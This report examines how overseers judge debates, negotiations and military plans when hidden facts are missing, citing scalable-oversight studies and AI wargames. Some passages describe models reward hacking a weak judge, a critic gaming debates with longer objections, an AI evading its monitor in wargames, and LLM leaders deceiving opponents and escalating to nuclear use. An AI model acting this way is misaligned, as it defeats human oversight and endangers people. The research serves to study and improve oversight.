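According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, all existing debate methods are insufficient in some way. One open problem is that human judges make systematic errors, which a debater could exploit. Another is that pieces of evidence may look independent but come from the same source, making an argument seem more stable than it is.

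### Weak chess players with strong advisers

A few experiments have tested whether a weak player can use advice from stronger players who may be lying. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed giving a chess player an AI adviser that might secretly aim to make the player lose. They noted that a deceptive adviser can say anything an honest one can. An honest adviser might have to avoid the best moves, since these sometimes look strange to people.

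*Deception Chess* describes a 2023 game in which a player faced a computer opponent with help from three human advisers. One adviser was honest and two were lying, and the player didn't know which was which. The player won, but afterward thought one of the liars was 70 percent likely to be the honest adviser.

That liar had gained trust partly by accident. The honest adviser had recommended an aggressive queen move. The liar also thought it was the best move and, to prevent it, made up a threat that the queen would be trapped. The player believed this and chose a safer move. Computer analysis later showed that the threat was real, so the lie had saved the player from a serious mistake. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach an easily won position, but everyone found this suspicious and the player refused.

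The player focused on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found comparing suggested moves much easier than thinking of good ones. This supports Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, at least when the skill gap is small. However, the opponent played poorly, and the most trusted of the lying advisers had been waiting for a chance to do real damage but never got one.

In a second game, a newcomer to chess had much stronger advisers and lost. The newcomer was short of time and followed a dishonest adviser's suggestion to capture a piece, which the honest adviser called a horrible blunder. The newcomer immediately lost the queen. Two games are too few to show how the skill gap affects the result, but the advisers in the second game had trouble explaining anything more than a move or two ahead.

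Also in 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used chess puzzles in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to study weak supervision without debate. They trained a strong language model on a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes, and measured how much of the performance gap between the two models this closed. The strong model could close more than 40 percent of the gap when the two were close in ability, but almost none with the weakest supervisors.

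### Measuring the effect of a skill gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. Language models of different abilities played several games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat oversight. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the two debaters are the other side. Mafia is much like Werewolf, with five villagers and one secret enemy. In the wargames, one model plays an AI system, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates events and decides who won.

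Each model received two Elo ratings for each game, one as an overseer and one as the overseen system. As in chess, the gap between the two sides' ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model understood the game, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model played as well as possible. Ratings in a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy roughly followed this pattern.

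Debate looked promising in tests. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters, presumably because each debater faced an equally capable rival. On another set of questions, more capable models performed about the same as less capable ones in both roles. All of these tests assumed that the debaters would oppose each other instead of cooperating to fool the judge.

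The study's best-known figures are about nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80 percent chance each have a 64 percent chance overall (0.8 × 0.8). Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for a total gap of 400 points in general rating. A gap of that size would give the stronger model about a 91 percent chance of winning a direct contest.

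| Game | Chance that nested oversight succeeds | 
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50 percent of the time. Random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so debate's lead over them is smaller than it looks. The figures come from lines fitted to single games between an overseer and another model, and nobody has observed a whole chain of oversight with these success rates. The low figures for Mafia and the wargames are still a reason for caution about strategic decisions, which are more like those games than like a quiz.

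### Experiments in 2026

Recent experiments mostly use questions with known answers, so researchers can tell whether the judge was right. Earlier studies found that debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. The benefit was smaller and less consistent when the judge could already see all the evidence.

People seem to benefit from debates between AI systems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote produced a larger gain, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

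The results for AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could have been due to chance. Letting judges discuss the case didn't reliably help either. In panels of copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it.

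Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, assessed whether it was correct, and a weaker model judged. Debate clearly helped in three of the five model combinations, where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so an overseer could get most of the benefit from a single independent critique.

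A very weak judge may also do better when the debaters cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI advisers work through their differences step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better on average with the cooperative method, while two stronger ones did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. Cooperation is risky for a strategic decision because two advisers who share a blind spot may simply agree.

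These three studies tested debate between models that had not been trained for it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used the verdicts of a weaker AI judge to train a model on mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for training on the correct answers.

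The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials, it learned to write longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting each critique to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can keep an honest critic from explaining a complicated flaw clearly.

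## Negotiation: judging a deal without knowing the other side's limits

A debate about a poker bluff stalls because neither side can show the judge the opponent's cards. In a price negotiation, the missing fact is often the other side's reservation price, the worst price it would still accept.

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price between those limits is better for both than no deal, and negotiation researchers call this range the bargaining zone. If they agree on $60, the seller knows they gained $20 but not that the buyer gained $40. The table shows how the same sale would look with other buyers.

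| Buyer's limit | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62 | $20 | $2 | 91% |
| $80 | $20 | $20 | 50% |
| $100 | $20 | $40 | 33% |
| $200 | $20 | $140 | 13% |

The price and the seller's gain are the same in every row, so an overseer cannot tell from them whether the seller bargained brilliantly or gave most of the value away. A failed negotiation is just as hard to judge. If the buyer's limit was $35, no price would have suited both sides and the seller was right to walk away. If it was $100, they missed out on a combined gain of $60.

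Even an overseer who later learns the buyer's limit can't judge the seller's offer by that alone, because the seller had to act without knowing it. Suppose the seller values the item at $40, can make only one offer, and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $100. The best choice is to ask $70, which succeeds half the time and gains $30 when it does, for an average of $15. Asking $50 succeeds five times in six but gains only about $8 on average. An overseer who rewards closed deals would push the seller toward the $50 offer.

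Occasionally the other side's reaction reveals something about its limit. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Are You an Overconfident Negotiator?* recounts how Andrew Carnegie wrote down a price of $480 million for his steel company in 1901, and J.P. Morgan accepted immediately. Carnegie later wondered aloud whether he should have asked for $100 million more, and Morgan replied that he would have paid it.

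An overseer can at least check a deal against their own side's limit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an AI agent whose client hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone, which the client could see was a failure without knowing anything about the seller.

### Why experience doesn't correct the mistake

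We might expect people who negotiate often to learn what the other side will accept. Richard Larrick and George Wu tested this in three experiments, reported in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*. Each experiment had between 156 and 266 business students at the University of Chicago. Half played buyers for a motorcycle manufacturer and half played sellers for a parts supplier, and they bargained for 45 minutes over the price of the parts. In the first two experiments, Larrick and Wu varied the size of the bargaining zone or what each side expected the other's limit to be. In the third, they paid students to estimate the other side's limit accurately.

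According to Medical Xpress' *Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (2007), students who negotiated believed they had captured between 56 and 72 percent of the available gain on average. The true average was 50 percent, because both sides of every deal were counted. The students had underestimated the range of deals both sides would accept, and paying them for accuracy did not remove the error.

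Larrick and Wu's explanation is that the other side's responses correct guesses that are too optimistic about its limit, but not guesses that are too pessimistic. Imagine many sellers whose buyers would all pay $100. Half of the sellers guess that the limit is $120 and half guess $80, so the average guess is right. Those who guess $120 ask for $115, are refused, and come down until they have a fairly good idea of the real limit. Those who guess $80 ask for $78, get it, and go on believing that the limit was $80. The average guess has now fallen to about $90. A seller who would have accepted $40 and got $78 thinks they took 95 percent of the possible gain, when they took 63 percent.

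Playing more hands reduces the effect of luck in poker, but making more deals doesn't help in the same way to judge a negotiator, because one who asks for too little can collect agreements for years without a refusal. An overseer might therefore treat a record with no refusals as a warning that the negotiator is asking for too little. Larrick and Wu recommend more ambitious first offers, and argue that the benefits outweigh the risk of putting the other side off.

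According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Did You Really Get a Great Deal?*, negotiators who always think they are getting 70 percent will rarely examine their own skills. But a long business relationship may do well if both parties think they won.

When the other side's limit is unknown, a negotiator's satisfaction is a poor guide to how good a deal is. In *Win-win in distributive negotiations*, Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,522 participants on the wording of offers. When the person making an offer asked how it compared with the recipient's minimum price, recipients made counteroffers more favorable to that person and also felt more satisfied. A client who asks only whether the negotiator is happy with a deal could therefore misjudge it.

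### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which researchers could see information that the AI negotiators' clients could not. The experiment was a week-long marketplace for 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting their clients.

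Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know what differed between the markets or which one was real until they had answered a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

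On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are large differences in a market with a median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

The clients' ratings showed almost none of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Opus's clients rated their satisfaction slightly higher, but that could easily have been chance. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference, so the sample is too small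 to show whether clients could detect a modest advantage.

The owner who received $38 for a broken bicycle had no obvious reason to complain, since the agent had found a buyer. Only the other run showed that the same buyer's agent would agree to $65. Replaying a negotiation this way shows a price the buyer was willing to pay, though not the buyer's limit. The weaker agent could therefore have got at least $27 more.

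Some clients had asked for aggressive tactics, such as opening with very low offers, and the replay also tested whether these worked. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had started with higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for that, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

Project Deal was a pilot among volunteers who worked for the same company, knew each other and traded mostly cheap things. It compared only two models, both Anthropic's, and only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. The price estimates use only completed deals, so if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimates may overstate its skill at haggling. The gap between stronger and weaker agents may also be smaller in other settings. In the retail negotiations that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with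 weaker agents paid only about 2 percent more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's.

In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices sent agents to trade books for them after a chat of about five minutes. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could measure how well an agent understood its client without relying on the client's satisfaction with the trade. The agents ordered 61 percent of pairs of books as their clients did, against 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model mattered more than the instructions. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their clients, and better haggling would not have fixed that.

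Nobody can rerun a negotiation with a person who remembers the first attempt, but an overseer can sometimes compare many similar deals. Chicago Booth's *In a Heated Negotiation?* reports a study of mediators in used-car sales between businesses, which adjusted for the vehicle, the seller's record, and the time and day. Mediators at the 75th percentile of performance were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than those at the 25th. Such comparisons need many fairly standard transactions, which a company selling one of its divisions won't have.

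### When both sides can gain

If the only issue is the price of a bicycle, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. The two sides still share an interest in reaching a deal, so the negotiation as a whole is not zero-sum. Most contracts cover several issues, which usually matter more to one side than the other. Suppose a supplier and a customer have agreed on a price and are considering two changes to the contract, with effects measured in thousands of dollars.

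| Change | Effect on supplier | Effect on customer |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver two weeks earlier | −15 | +40 |
| Pay on signing instead of on delivery | +30 | −10 |
| Both changes | +15 | +30 |

If the negotiators sign the contract without the two changes, both firms lose money that nobody else receives. A supplier's overseer who looks at one issue at a time would miss this, because early delivery alone looks like a concession. The overseer can criticize such a contract without deciding who deserved the larger share, because both sides would prefer a different one. The supplier can check for a missed gain by proposing an exchange of this kind after the main terms are settled. If the customer accepts, both firms could have done better than the original contract. A refusal proves less, since the customer may be holding out for a better exchange.

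Negotiators often seem to miss deals that would be better for both sides. The negotiation researcher Max Bazerman puts the share of pairs who missed an outcome they both preferred at 39 percent, and he blames the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss. *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* found that people typically start with this assumption, though many discover joint gains as they talk. Those who missed or underestimated the potential for joint gain earned less. Larrick and Wu suspect that negotiators also overestimate how many of the mutually beneficial trades they have found.

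Equilibrium is a much weaker standard here than in poker. Suppose the bicycle's seller and buyer each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both write $60, neither gains by changing alone. The seller, for example, would lose the sale by writing more and get a lower price by writing less. The same is true if both write $90, or any other price in the zone. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value, but these equilibria range from one where the seller gains nothing to one where the buyer gains nothing.

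A bargainer who wins a larger share of each deal can still earn less overall. *Why Overconfidence Creates an Inefficient Equilibrium* reports an experiment with 298 people in which confident bargainers did better than their partners but worse in absolute terms. For example, a seller who takes 70 percent of a $60 bargaining zone but reaches agreement only half the time would average $21, while one who always settles for half would average $30.

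A deal also has effects after it is signed. Novemsky and Schweitzer, in *What makes negotiators happy*, note that dissatisfied negotiators may be less likely to keep to an agreement or to deal with the same person again. A supplier who squeezes an extra $50,000 from a customer, and thereby loses future contracts worth $20,000 a year for five years, loses more than it gains, but an overseer who scores each contract separately will reward it. AI agents negotiating for clients may soon face this choice routinely. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other party.

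### Competitions between AI negotiators

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In a competition, unlike in a real contract negotiation, the organizers decide what every outcome is worth to each side. They therefore know both sides' limits and can calculate exactly how much value each agent won and how much the two left unclaimed.

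The largest so far is an international competition organized by researchers at MIT. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes how participants wrote and repeatedly refined instructions for language-model agents, which then negotiated with each other. MIT Sloan puts the final total at more than 180,000 negotiations, with entrants from over 40 countries. Every agent faced every other, in scenarios ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues. The organizers took the idea from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. Ruthless agents did not do best, although many entrants had assumed they would. Some classic principles of human negotiation held up, but the agents also used new tactics that appear only between AI agents.

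*PieArena* (2026) added a comparison with people. The researchers selected a varied group from 326 language models to test, and collected more than 25,000 negotiations between agents and 167 sessions with people at an elite business school. Fixed formulas determined what each deal was worth, so the scores didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the bargaining. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that the agents the researchers built outperformed trained MBA students.

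Newer tests cover more kinds of negotiator. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put nine language models into simulated freight markets with negotiators based on fixed rules, search, optimization and machine learning. Each model played 40 simulated days as a carrier and 40 as a shipper, with the same counterparts and rivals, so easier opposition could not explain differences between models. In December 2026, Yale announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, but the announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), did not name the winner.

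A high score in these contests is evidence that an agent bargains well in general, but only weak evidence that it got a good price from a particular supplier whose limit nobody knows. A high-scoring agent may even make elementary mistakes. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, describes a test in which nine models made 6,156 shopping trips and took an obviously fake bargain in 37 percent of them. Claude Opus was the only model that never took it. The testers had planted the bargain, so they could count these errors without estimating anybody's reservation price.

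### Spotting a deceptive proposal

An overseer may also want to know whether the other side means what it promises. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players make private agreements before each turn, then reveal their moves at the same time, so anyone can break a promise without warning.

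Wongkamjan and colleagues used part of CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate how well each player would do after any combination of moves. When one player proposes a plan to another, the recipient can accept or refuse, and the sender can keep or break the promise. If *R* is the recipient's estimated result and *S* is the sender's, three numbers describe the offer:

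- bait = *R*(accept, keep) − *R*(refuse, keep)
- switch = *R*(accept, keep) − *R*(accept, break)
- edge = *S*(accept, break) − *S*(refuse, break)

Suppose Italy promises France to attack Germany if France moves an army away from the border. France would score 10 if both kept the deal, 7 if only Italy did, and 2 if only France did. The bait is what France gains by complying if Italy keeps its word, which is 3 (10 − 7). The switch is what France loses if it complies and Italy betrays it, which is 8 (10 − 2). If Italy's betrayal would earn Italy 9 with France's army gone and 5 with it still there, the edge is the difference, 4. The offer is suspicious because it is attractive to France but dangerous to accept, and Italy would gain by breaking it.

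A small neural network combined the three numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers trained it on messages from games whose players had marked their own lies, then tested it on 1,000 others, of which 80 were lies. It caught 19 of the 80 and raised one false alarm, so 95 percent of its warnings were right. They also asked a small version of the language model Llama 3.1 to judge the messages directly. Llama flagged 45.5 percent of them and caught 55 percent of the lies, but fewer than one in ten of its warnings was right. Flagging messages at random would have done nearly as well. Much stronger language models exist now, so this comparison is better evidence of the calculation's value than of what language models can do.

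The method flagged 1.4 percent of messages in a larger collection of games between people and CICERO. Human reviewers compared the senders' promises with their moves and confirmed 73 percent of the warnings. Wongkamjan and colleagues have not yet tested whether such warnings help players during a game, and they acknowledge that deceivers could learn from the method too.

Of the 61 lies the program missed in the first test, 41 contained no explicit proposal for it to analyze. That is a serious gap for business negotiations, where a typical lie is "I can't go above $70". The calculation also requires knowing the sender's payoffs. In Diplomacy, everyone knows that the players all want territory, but an overseer reviewing a contract would first have to estimate what the other company gains by breaking it.

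### Giving both limits to a neutral party

The parties could supply the missing limits by reporting them to a neutral mediator. Suppose the mediator sets the bicycle's price halfway between the two reported limits. If the seller honestly reports $40 and the buyer honestly reports $100, the price is $70. But if the buyer reports $80 instead, the price falls to $60. A buyer who routinely understates their limit will also lose some good deals. If the seller's true limit were $85, the mediator would find no overlap, although the two could have shared a gain of $15.

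According to *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, both the chance of agreement and the total gain would be highest if each side reported its limit honestly. But honesty is not an equilibrium, because each side can claim a larger share by misstating its limit.

The incentive is weaker if the neutral party only grades the negotiators and has no say in the price. Both clients could submit sealed limits before the talks, and the neutral party would open them after the deal. Each client has some reason to be honest, since a false limit would spoil the assessment of its own negotiator. But the grade can reveal the other side's limit. A seller who gained $20 and learns that this was a third of the total can work out that the buyer would have paid $100, and will remember it next time. The neutral party could avoid this by reporting only an average over many deals with different partners.

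Some limits also change during the talks. If a buyer discovers that the bicycle's frame is cracked, the most they will pay drops, and a sensible price would look poor for the seller when compared with the buyer's sealed figure. The neutral party would therefore need to know what each side learned during the talks.

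## Military plans: feasibility checks, wargames and red teams

A commander choosing among courses of action has to find out whether friendly forces can carry out each plan and whether it would work against an enemy who reacts. The staff can check feasibility against fuel, time, distance and the forces available. To judge how the plan would hold up once the enemy reacts, the staff needs a model of the enemy, because no neutral party can collect the enemy's actual intentions.

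Suppose a relief column must reach a besieged town within six hours. Its trucks average 30 kilometers an hour and carry fuel for 200 kilometers. The southern road is 120 kilometers long and the northern one 150, so the trips take four and five hours. Both plans are feasible, and an overseer can confirm this without knowing anything about the enemy.

The enemy has one force that can block either road. The table gives the column's chance of getting through.

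| Road | If the road is clear | If the enemy blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| South | 90% | 20% |
| North | 80% | 40% |

Intelligence officers think there is a 70 percent chance that the enemy is waiting on the northern road. On that estimate, the southern road succeeds 69 percent of the time (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20) and the northern road 52 percent. But if the enemy can watch the column leave and move in time to block it, the southern road succeeds only 20 percent of the time and the northern road 40 percent. The northern road is then the better choice, although the distances and the fuel are the same. If the column could hide its choice, it could randomize, like the airport patrols. By taking the southern road with probability 4/11 and the northern road otherwise, it would succeed about 58 percent of the time wherever the enemy waited.

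### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams built AI planning tools, and the Air Force compared their work with that of military battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during operations. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the first experiment dealt with which actions are possible and permissible against a given target or unit, the second with choosing a weapon for each target, and the third with whole courses of action.

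In the second experiment, a tool produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the tool's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example was a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors are harder for a person to catch than blatant ones.

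The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive. It reported that the software was about as accurate as people and that, in one case, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person checking 6,000 solutions as fast as they arrived would have 0.6 seconds for each. If 70 percent were valid, about 1,800 would contain an error.

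The third experiment produced the best-known figures. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported for the Air Force that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the human planners' options. The tools needed less than a minute, while the human planners typically took around 19 minutes.

It is unclear who rated the plans. Henley names no raters and gives no scoring rules, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports only that the Air Force evaluated them. The meaning of "viable" is somewhat clearer. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) explain it as essentially whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said the tools considered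 risk, fuel, time, routes and the grouping of forces.

Neither account mentions an enemy who reacted to the plans. The planners' briefing papers included each missile's and jammer's probability of defeating a given target, so the calculation represented the enemy at least as a set of fixed numbers. The 70 percent estimate for the relief column was similar, and it was useful only as long as the enemy stayed put. The 97 percent is therefore evidence about whether the plans were feasible, and perhaps about whether their tactics were sound against a static enemy, but not about how often they would have succeeded against an opponent trying to defeat them.

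Even as a measure of feasibility, the comparison was tilted toward the machines. Richards and Arrington note that the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and translated the narrative documents before giving its software the problem, and that the whole experiment was a two-week sprint. The Air Force also compared the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the problems were deliberately outside the human planners' normal training, and that the planners had an hour to work on them under stress. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot details that the software retained.

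None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of the Air Force's 13 steps toward an executable plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "80% solutions" and a good starting point. The experiments continued in 2026, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered a further round in September.

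An overseer could check feasibility without trusting the tool or the raters by having a second program recompute the fuel and flight times. But this check covers only the factors that somebody thought to list. A program that omits clouds will pass the infrared weapon even in cloudy weather. In the third experiment, people had to add the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it.

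### How a staff plays the enemy

Under American doctrine, military staffs check whether a plan is feasible before they wargame it. *Joint Planning* tells them to drop any course of action that is not adequate, feasible, acceptable, complete and clearly different from the others. A plan is feasible if the force can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources it has.

This kind of wargame is a structured conversation with three steps: action, reaction and counteraction. The operations officer might begin by sending the relief column out on the southern road. The intelligence officer, playing the enemy, moves the blocking force to a bridge. The operations officer responds by sending engineers ahead to prepare a crossing upstream. The staff estimates losses and delays, records what each unit must do and when, and moves on to the next critical event. It may also identify a decision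 that the commander will face during the operation, such as whether to turn back once scouts report the bridge blocked.

If each side has three sensible options at each step, one exchange allows 27 lines of play for every plan. A staff with an afternoon can follow only a few of them. Doctrine therefore directs the staff to consider the enemy's most likely course of action and, if time allows, the most dangerous one. The enemy's best reply to the plan may be neither of these. For example, the enemy's most dangerous option in general could be a tank attack, while the best reply to a plan that relies on one bridge is to blow up the bridge.

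The intelligence officer also works for the same commander as the planners and has probably sat through the same briefings. In a wargame with a live opposing side, separate players take the enemy's role, see only what the enemy would see, and try to win. They can find a reply that the planners never considered. If they defeat the plan, that is stronger evidence than if they fail, as with the trained attackers in Go. There is also less evidence than in Go, because a large wargame may be played only once.

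Military writers often distinguish a red cell, which plays the enemy's moves, from a red team, which has the broader job of questioning the plan's assumptions and reasoning. A red cell might block the southern road, while a red team might ask why everyone assumes that the town can hold out for six hours, or that the enemy wants to stop the column at all. A red team needs to be independent because officers seldom advance their careers by showing that the commander's preferred plan will fail.

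### Millennium Challenge 2002

An opposing side can show only what the umpires allow. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a wargame that combined computer simulation with live forces. It involved about 13,500 people and cost around $250 million. The American side tested new concepts of rapid, networked warfare against a fictional Persian Gulf country. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy forces.

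Van Riper expected the Americans to listen to radio traffic, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. After receiving an ultimatum, he attacked first, with a salvo of missiles and a swarm of small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank at least 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organizers then restored the ships and continued. They told Van Riper's side to switch on air-defense radars where American forces could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing troops ashore. Van Riper gave up command partway through and later complained publicly that the exercise had been scripted. Joint Forces Command announced that the game had supported its main concepts, but acknowledged in its final report that it had constrained the enemy so much that the ending was scripted.

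Restoring the ships was reasonable for training, because thousands of troops were waiting to practice landings and other operations, and ending the exercise in its first days would have wasted most of it. The mistake was to use the later American victory as evidence that the concepts would work against an opponent free to choose its replies. The umpires had ruled out the enemy's best replies, so the victory was evidence only about an enemy who could not make them.

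The sinking of the fleet depended on umpires' rulings too, including how many missiles a ship can stop and how quickly a courier can deliver an order. An overseer reading a wargame report should therefore ask for the rulings as well as the result. If the plan succeeds only when one disputed ruling favors it, the staff needs to investigate that ruling.

### Language models as players

Language models can play a wargame hundreds of times in the time people need for one. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in three opening situations. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peaceful diplomacy to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. All five models tended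 to escalate, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and sometimes even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Those simulations had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), teams drawn from 214 national security experts played a fictional US-China crisis, and language models then played the same scenario. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on particular actions and on how much violence they took their instructions to call for. The models' choices also depended on whether the researchers asked for a decision directly or had the model write out a team's discussion first. The simulated discussions were poor, with hardly any disagreement.

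Lamparth and colleagues also varied the backgrounds of the simulated players. Describing them all as pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what they did. Describing a particular enemy general in a prompt may therefore not be enough to make a model act like that general.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old. In 2025, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested seven somewhat newer models on 400 expert-written foreign-policy scenarios in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Some models recommended escalation considerably more often than others, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among those that recommended it less often. A staff that changes its software supplier may therefore unintentionally make its simulated enemy more or less aggressive.

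Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They reasoned about what their opponents believed, and sometimes announced one intention and acted on another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

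GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and won none of them, but when it knew there was a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won three-quarters of the games. An overseer who had watched only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it would play with a deadline.

Payne's tournament had no human teams, so it can't separate the models' inclinations from the effect of rules that made nuclear weapons available. The 95 percent therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast of what such models would do in a real crisis. For judging plans, the studies are useful mainly for showing that a simulated enemy can be fluent and cunning and still choose differently from the people it is supposed to represent. Planners who test against it might reject a plan that provokes the simulated leader but would deter a human one, or accept a plan that would fail against a leader who is willing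 to wait.

### Language models as umpires

Language models can also determine what happens after each move. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system for written wargames in which people or models can fill every role, including the control team that rules on the results. Engels and colleagues' wargames also used a model as umpire.

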